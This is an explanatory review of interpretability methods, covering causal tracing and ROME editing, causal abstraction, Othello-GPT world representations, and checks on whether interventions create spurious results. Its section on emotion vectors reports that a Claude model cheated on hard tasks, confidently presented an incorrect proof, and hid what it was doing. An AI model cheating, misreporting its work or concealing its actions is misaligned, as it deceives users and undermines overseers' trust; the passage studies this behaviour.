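In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject tokens, "Space Needle". They then restored one activation at a time and measured how much each restoration raised the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle".

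Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which was expected because the model produces its answer there.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, Meng and colleagues restored activations but kept the later MLPs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so information from those layers probably reached the answer through the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed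 that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries the facts to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that converts a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value that holds what the model knows about it. ROME first finds a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. It then changes W so that k produces v*. In the simplest case, the formula is

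W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For k = (1, 0), changing the value from (2, 1) to (0, 3) adds (−2, 2) to the first column of W. A key at a right angle to k, such as (0, 1), still gives its old value. The full method also accounts for how keys vary in ordinary text, to reduce interference with other facts. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The edits appeared to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts, but the tracing results were less precise than they looked. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with 145 matched pairs of facts. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as word replacement did, and the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared with replacement. They also tested restoring several neighbouring MLPs together, as Meng and colleagues had done. In the original set-up, which used noise and measured probability,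 this gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda don't call the original results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. But their findings weaken the case for any particular layer more than the case for a broad region.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. The tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it knew. ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere.

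They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.91, for example, would score 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. They also compared how well the tracing effect and the choice of layer predicted the score across layers:

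| Information used to predict ROME's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at that one layer. But this can't explain the whole finding. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%, even when they made editing resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway.

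Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer may override what the model has gathered at others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, edits across those layers should be expected to succeed, and their success is poor evidence that a fact was originally in the edited layer.

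Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this last point with an experiment on truthfulness. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B. Steering these heads with a standard method produced better answers than steering random heads. This may not mean the chosen heads were special, because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so the method may simply have suited those heads.

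Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets often worked as well as the chosen set. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five each made the model about as truthful as adjusting heads throughout the model did, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

They conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. The result supports this, but it doesn't show that the chosen heads play no part in the model's normal truthfulness. A trained edit may create a new way of producing truthful answers that doesn't use the old one. To find out which heads the unedited model relies on, researchers would have to patch or remove heads in that model as it answers.

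### What a location tells you

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, without saying what those parts compute. A careful claim based on patching also specifies the inputs and the comparison. For example, one might say that activations at the subject's last token, in certain layers, carry information that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre, and that restoring them brings back half of the logit difference. This doesn't imply that the weights in those layers store the fact, since an earlier layer may have supplied it. Other parts might also be able to produce the same answer, and an edit might work better elsewhere.

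Mueller and colleagues separate explaining a behaviour from finding a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues don't say their result refutes causal tracing. They point out that tracing helped show that the subject's last token matters, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. The disagreement is mainly about whether tracing can identify the best layer to edit, especially for an individual fact.

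*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports newer results that fit this narrower view. It studies models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing again pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results. Even in a good location, edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the method had prepared them only for the state where the whole answer was still hidden. Including partly completed answers when preparing the edit fixed much of the problem.

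A circuit's location can also change as a model learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for the circuits behind several tasks while they fine-tuned two language models. The circuits moved substantially, even for tasks that the models already did well, and the attention parts moved more than the MLPs. Some training methods locate a circuit, then freeze everything outside it to protect the model's other abilities. If the circuit would otherwise have moved, such a method may freeze parts that the model would have come to use.

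## Testing what an internal state stands for

Patching can show that a state affects the output without showing what the state stands for. To find that out, researchers need a case in which the possible interpretations predict different outputs, as they do for the unit that might represent either dogs or grass.

### Predicting the result of a swap

Causal abstraction is a method for making such predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version in which researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and match each of the algorithm's variables to a place in the network. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. If the algorithm describes the network well, the two outputs agree.

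Their example is a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c and stores the intermediate sum a + b at some location L. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. If the algorithm instead takes its intermediate sum from the source input (4, 5, 6), the answer becomes (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. So the researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite L with the state L has on (4, 5, 6), and check whether the output is 12.

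A single correct output isn't enough. Each number in this source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base, so the output would also be 12 if L held a + c or b + c. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates all the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
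| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. This test can also show that a probe's result is misleading. A probe may decode c from L because the two happen to correlate, but if every swap changes the output as a + b predicts, the network isn't using L to carry c.

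Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network can score badly on this measure without making a mistake on ordinary inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that correctly computes "p and q" for all four combinations of true and false. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two intermediate variables to swap, so there are 32 tests. The network fails six and scores 26/32, or 81.25%.

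### Searching for the right directions

A low score may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with another network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

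The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". Replacing p with its value from the input (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". If the researchers assume that h₁ holds p and replace −0.34 with 0.60, its value on (1, 1), the total rises only to 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

But the hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researchers rotate them back, the two coordinates are p and q. If they then replace the first coordinate and rotate forward again, they get (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, so the answer is now "true". The algorithm was right, but p lay along a direction that involves both units.

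Distributed alignment search looks for such rotations automatically. It keeps the network fixed and repeatedly adjusts a rotation so that swaps along chosen coordinates give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tried it on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm they tested for first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. In the network's first layer, the search reached 100% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best match between variables and groups of whole neurons and about 50% for guessing.

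A state can match a variable perfectly in a test and still be mislabelled. The same researchers studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a state that perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could also split that state almost perfectly (97–98%) into parts for the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a state for the relation from a state for the pair of words. In the network that compares objects, a similar attempt to find an object's identity inside the "these two match" state did no better than guessing, so that state does seem to represent the relation.

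### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known attempt to identify what a network's states stand for is the study of Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

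Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E6", without the board or the rules. Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

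They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe that was a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network.

Next, they edited the board that the probe read. For example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read a white disc at E6 as black. Later layers also draw on unedited activations, so they repeated the adjustment at each one. To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the model's top predictions, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The average was 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. The model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board even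 when no real game could have reached that board.

A nonlinear probe leaves doubt about what the network itself computed because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe might have computed the board from simpler information. The probe's poor results on an untrained network count against this but don't rule it out, since a trained network may hold useful information without combining it into a board.

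### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% using the black and white labels.

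The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when s × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of s and t equals that product, but a small neural network can compute it. The 75% score fits this explanation. About 53% of squares in the test positions were empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time.

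With a linear code, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by simply adding a direction to the activations at each layer.

| Edit to one square | Errors with no edit | Errors after editing with the nonlinear probe | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who owns the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

On any single turn, changing "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing one colour to the other, so a single edit can't show whether the internal state represents ownership or colour. The evidence for ownership comes from comparing turns. The same directions work on both players' turns, whereas directions for colour would have to switch between "mine" and "yours" each turn. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

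Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks' representations are often misaligned with the natural variables of what they model. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board differs from how people usually describe it, but it suits the task well. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, so a player needs to know whose discs are whose and can ignore their colour.

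### How far the board explains the moves

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. This seems too simple for the second half of a game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board state late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. So the board state can change the model's late moves, but the model may not normally rely on it for all of them.

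The representation may also be less general than the word "board" suggests. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained Othello models further on small, new tasks, then checked whether they generalised as a system that relied on the board would. They did not, even though nearly all the moves they predicted in Othello were legal. This is compatible with the editing results, which concern only the original task, but it suggests that the models have a state for predicting Othello moves rather than a general model of the board that they use whenever it would help.

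*MetaOthello* (2026) introduces a way to separate the board from the moves that led to it. In ordinary Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so a state that seems to track the board might instead track a pattern in the moves. *MetaOthello* varies the rules so that the same moves lead to different boards in different games. The state should then differ between those games if it represents the board, but not if it represents only the moves.

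### Can any network match any algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues found a simple code by choosing better labels. They could instead have kept the old labels and allowed a more complicated map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing more complicated maps can make causal abstraction meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different states at every layer, and that at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.

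A map can relabel each state as a pair made up of the algorithm's variable and an identifier for the input. Swapping the variable creates a new pair, which usually corresponds to no real input. The map must still convert that pair back into a state, but nothing restricts which one, so it can produce a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. All the swaps then succeed because the map itself carries out the algorithm, much as a flexible probe can learn a task that the network never solved.

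Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used language models and the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" after John has given something away. Their algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appeared. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues also found that they could expose such maps by testing them on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training data. The maps' accuracy on these sentences was low. Linear maps were less prone to the problem, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability as the model trained. But the researchers don't recommend allowing only linear maps in every case, because some networks seem to encode information nonlinearly.

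Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a match under a strange map is still real in a minimal sense, since the map lets researchers control the network, but that it lacks explanatory value. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A good account of a network should likewise predict its behaviour on inputs that researchers did not use to find the match. Simple maps are more likely to pass this test because they stay closer to the way the network uses its states.

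This is a better standard than requiring every map to be linear, because it allows for complicated codes and rejects the maps that failed on new names. But it doesn't rule out every false match.

### A false match that generalises

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs in the way the algorithm requires, and the other changes the output when pushed. A swap can use the first to set how far it pushes along the second, even if the network never connects them.

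Take a network that adds two-digit numbers and has already worked out the number of tens, r, elsewhere. At the layer under study, it also holds two other numbers. One is c, a copy of the carry that nothing reads, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The other is s, which is normally 0 but would change the answer if it weren't, because the network outputs r + s tens. The researchers describe this state with two new coordinates:

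u = c and v = s − c, so that s = u + v

For 27 + 64 = 91, r is 9, c is 1 and s is 0, so u = 1 and v = −1. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so its u is 0. Replacing u in the first sum with this 0 gives s = 0 − 1 = −1, and the network outputs 81. An algorithm with a carry variable predicts the same output, and its predictions would also match for every other pair of sums, including new ones. But the network never used c, and setting both c and s to zero would leave all its normal answers unchanged.

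*Parasite Features* reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation appeared to find a carry variable, and swapping it changed the answers as predicted on sums held back for testing. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it unchanged. The researchers accept that other parts of the model could have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the carry variable, but not proof.

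They also looked for a match that made no sense. In a Pythia model, they found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. For comparison, they tested the real agreement in number between subjects and verbs, and found that the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Checking where ordinary inputs lie can therefore help expose a false match that swaps alone would miss.

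### What else could the emotion vectors stand for?

The emotion vectors in Claude raise the same problem as the dogs on grass. Sofroniew and colleagues built the "desperate" vector from stories about desperate characters, who usually have few options left. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track features of the situation, such as how many options remain or whether someone is watching. Steering with them would still change behaviour, because emotions and situations go together in human writing.

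Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's published safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model struggled with a task, its "desperate" signal rose, then fell once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one case, the model was asked for a proof that didn't exist, and its signals for hope and satisfaction rose as it confidently presented an incorrect one. Peiris argues that the signals were following the situation, since the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. But people also feel relieved when they find a shortcut, and satisfied with a proof whose mistake they haven't noticed, so we would expect the same pattern if the signals reflected something like the model's own feelings.

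Steering the model toward "paranoia", an emotional state, or "perfectionist", a personality trait, made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. This result is harder to explain by emotion alone, and something the two share, such as caution, may matter more. Peiris adds that the emotional reading is hard to refute because one can always propose a different emotion for each kind of bad behaviour. The situational reading is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which features of a situation matter.

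Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found active features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat there, anyone who monitored only emotions would miss this behaviour. But that result wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector stands for when it is active.

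To find out, researchers would have to separate emotion from situation, for example with stories like these:

| Character | "Desperate" vector if it tracks emotion | "Desperate" vector if it tracks remaining options |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate, few options | high | high |
| Calm, few options | low | high |
| Desperate, many options | high | low |
| Calm, many options | low | low |

The middle two rows distinguish the readings, but they show only what the vector tracks. To test what drives behaviour, researchers could build one direction from the difference between desperate and calm characters, averaged over both situations, and another from the difference between few and many options, averaged over both emotions. They could then swap activity along each direction between prompts and see which swap changes how often the model cheats.

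A lack of options and a representation of desperation might both contribute to cheating, because the lack of options could activate the representation, which then makes cheating more likely. In that case, cutting the number of options in the prompt should affect cheating less than usual if activation along the desperation direction is held at the value it had before the cut. If the effect stayed the same, the lack of options would be influencing cheating through something other than that representation.

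### Does content do any causal work?

Suppose researchers have shown beyond doubt that a state in Othello-GPT stands for "this square is mine". One might still object that only the numbers that make up the state (its vehicle) affect the next move, and that what they stand for (its content) has no effect. The later layers only multiply and add the numbers they receive, so the output would have been the same if a random number generator had produced those numbers and they stood for nothing.

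The philosopher Fred Dretske answered this objection in 1988 by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the heating. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets off the process. The structuring cause is what made the process work this way, such as the electrician who connected the strip to the heating. Dretske argued that content can be a structuring cause in animals that learn. Learning strengthens the connection between an internal state that indicates food and the movements that obtain it, so the state comes to control those movements because it indicates food.

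Training could give content the same role in a network. Othello-GPT learned to use the "mine" state because the state tracked who owned the square, which improved the network's predictions. Researchers can test this kind of claim. If they think a network uses a state because it indicates dogs, they can train a second copy on photographs in which dogs and grass no longer tend to appear together, and see whether a similar state still comes to control the output.

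However, a network that got the same weights by accident would make the same moves without this history. Dretske's account therefore explains why the network has its present connections, but it doesn't give content any extra influence over a particular output.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. On Shea's account, an internal state represents something if it has a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation, and the system exploits that relation to perform a function that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped. If Othello-GPT makes an illegal move to E6, for example, its activations fully explain why it chose that move. Explaining why the move was a mistake requires comparing the board the model represented with the real one.

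Geiger, Harding and Icard note that, for Shea, a vehicle can be a set of possible activations instead of a single neuron. This fits the Othello results, where many activations count as "mine" for a given square. Replacing any of them with one that counts as "yours" should change which moves the model treats as legal. The difference between the two sets is then a cause of the output in Woodward's sense, even though every individual change is a change in numbers.

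Jacqueline Harding set out three criteria for saying that a state represents a property in a given task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. In Othello-GPT, probes provide evidence that a state carries the information, and editing the state provides evidence that the model uses it.

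Misrepresentation is harder to establish. An experimenter can force a state to take the wrong value, as Li and colleagues did, but natural errors would be better evidence. Even then, one could argue that the network made no error and was following a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it predicts behaviour on new inputs or because the wider system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them.

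Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves offer a natural test. An error rate of 0.01% per move over the 3.8 million games that Li and colleagues held back would give roughly 20,000 cases. Researchers could read the model's internal board just before each illegal move. If the move would have been legal on that board, the model probably misrepresented the position. If the internal board was correct, the mistake must have arisen later or by a route that didn't use the board.

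## Checking that the intervention did not create the result

An intervention can produce the predicted change in behaviour for reasons largely unrelated to how the system normally works. The intervention may have changed more than the intended variable, put the network into a state it never normally reaches, or activated a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. Some methods also find apparent structure in networks that have learned nothing, and others are too weak to detect a real effect. Researchers can check for each of these problems.

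### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested whether edits change the intended variable and nothing else. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys", followed by a blank for the verb, which must agree in number with "boy", not "keys". They edited the subject's number in the activation at the blank, then used separate validation probes to read both nouns' numbers from the edited activation. They trained these probes on sentences that weren't used to build the edits, and balanced the sentences so that one noun's number didn't predict the other's.

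Completeness measures how close the validation probe's answer comes to the intended one. For an edit that sets the variable to a new value, the formula is

completeness = 1 − δ(probe's probabilities, intended probabilities)

Here δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For an edit that removes the variable, the intended result is an even split between its k values:

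completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × δ(probe's probabilities, even split)

A 90% to 10% split differs from an even split by 0.4, so with two values completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the other variable. It is 1 − δ(before, after) / m, where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 40%, the change is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 0.5. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a reliability score, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low. The table gives results for four of their six methods in BERT's last layer, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability score.

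| Method | What it does to the variable | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes it (linear) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it (linear) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers. INLP deletes the directions the classifiers use, while AlterRep moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries. The difference in reliability therefore comes from how each method uses the classifiers. In every layer, methods that set a new value were more complete than methods that delete information. The nonlinear methods that set a new value were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

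The researchers suggest that removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. Making "boy" plural should give a state like the one for "boys", but no English noun lacks a number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased state. This also makes the low completeness scores hard to interpret. If a probe predicts "singular" with 95% confidence for every erased state, its predictions carry no information about the subject's number, yet completeness is only 0.1. Checking whether the probe's predictions still vary with the true number would show more directly whether the information had survived.

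More reliable methods also changed BERT's verb choices more, which the researchers take as support for their measure. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a perfect reversal should turn nearly every correct answer into a wrong one, while a perfect removal should only reduce accuracy to chance. The selectivity score covers only one other variable, so an edit could score well and still disturb the verb's tense or the sentence's meaning.

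### States that the network would not reach

Combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. Activation patching of individual neurons can therefore create unnatural states, even though every number it inserts comes from a real input.

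They then measured how far edited states in language models were from natural ones. They tested three methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping directions found by a version of distributed alignment search. Their main measure, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 move an average of (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 to reach 1, 2 and 6. Two samples of natural states also differ somewhat, so they used the distance between two such samples as a baseline. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states was larger than this baseline.

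An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer computes only h₁ − h₂, adding (1, 1) to the activation changes nothing that follows. But the edit changes each term of the subtraction, so it could mislead someone measuring what each connection contributes. Whether an unnatural state matters therefore depends on the claim. In slides about the work, Grant and colleagues contrast claiming to have found "a computational pathway that does X" with claiming to have found "the" pathway. An edit that activates a pathway the system doesn't normally use could support the first claim but still be poor evidence for the second.

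Grant and colleagues give an example of harm in a small network. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). An experimenter might add this difference to B states to turn them into A states.

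| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works on both B states, but it works on the first only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. An experimenter who checked only the answers would see a perfect result.

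An edit can also have effects that the original test misses. In an extended version of this network, the first edited state gives the answer "A" when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and a third answer, "C", when the signal is higher. No natural state gives "C" while the signal is below 1. The researchers therefore recommend repeating interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the edited states are from natural ones.

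### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the problem when researchers train a method to find the right directions. They add a penalty based on the difference between the edited state ĥ and a target h*, the average of natural states that have the values the edit should produce:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a small artificial task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers warn that a hidden path may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

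The target can also be unnatural, because an average of natural states isn't always natural. In the network above, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are zero at that average, so the network doesn't classify it as "A".

The same problem arises when natural states lie along a curve. If the states for the twelve months form a circle, the point halfway between January and July is the centre, which is equally far from every month. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, avoid the centre by moving around the circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a one-dimensional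 manifold) through them, then replaced the model's activation with points along either this curve or a straight line.

When the intervention followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When it followed straight lines, the probability tended to jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The researchers measured how natural the outputs were by adding up, over the whole path, their distance from the model's usual output distributions.

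| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths were about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs on average. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found were closer to the curve than straight lines were, but they matched it much less closely for ages than for the other tasks.

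This is good evidence that some of the strange behaviour under steering comes from the path rather than the variable. Other checks are still needed. Points between the averages are estimates of natural states, and the method requires enough examples to fit the curve. Layer 28 is near the end of the model, so control over the answer there does not show how the model worked out the day.

### The subspace illusion

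Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for a swap to open an unused path even when it moves the state along only one direction. Their example is a network whose input x is +1 or −1 and which has three hidden units. Unit c equals x, but nothing reads it. Unit d is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed. Unit e equals x and supplies the answer:

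y = 2d + e

On the input −1, units c and d are (−1, 0) and the output is −1. On the input +1, the units are (1, 0). Suppose an experimenter patches from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The new state is (0, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, as if the input had changed. But copying both c and d gives (1, 0), which leaves the output at −1. As with the unread carry in the addition example, the partial patch switched on d, which is normally dormant, because of a difference in c, which is disconnected from the output.

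The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" after John has given something away. They used distributed alignment search to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the model's main activations after that layer, which combine the outputs of all layers up to that point. Earlier work on the circuit for this task had found no important role for this MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

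| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Main activations after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
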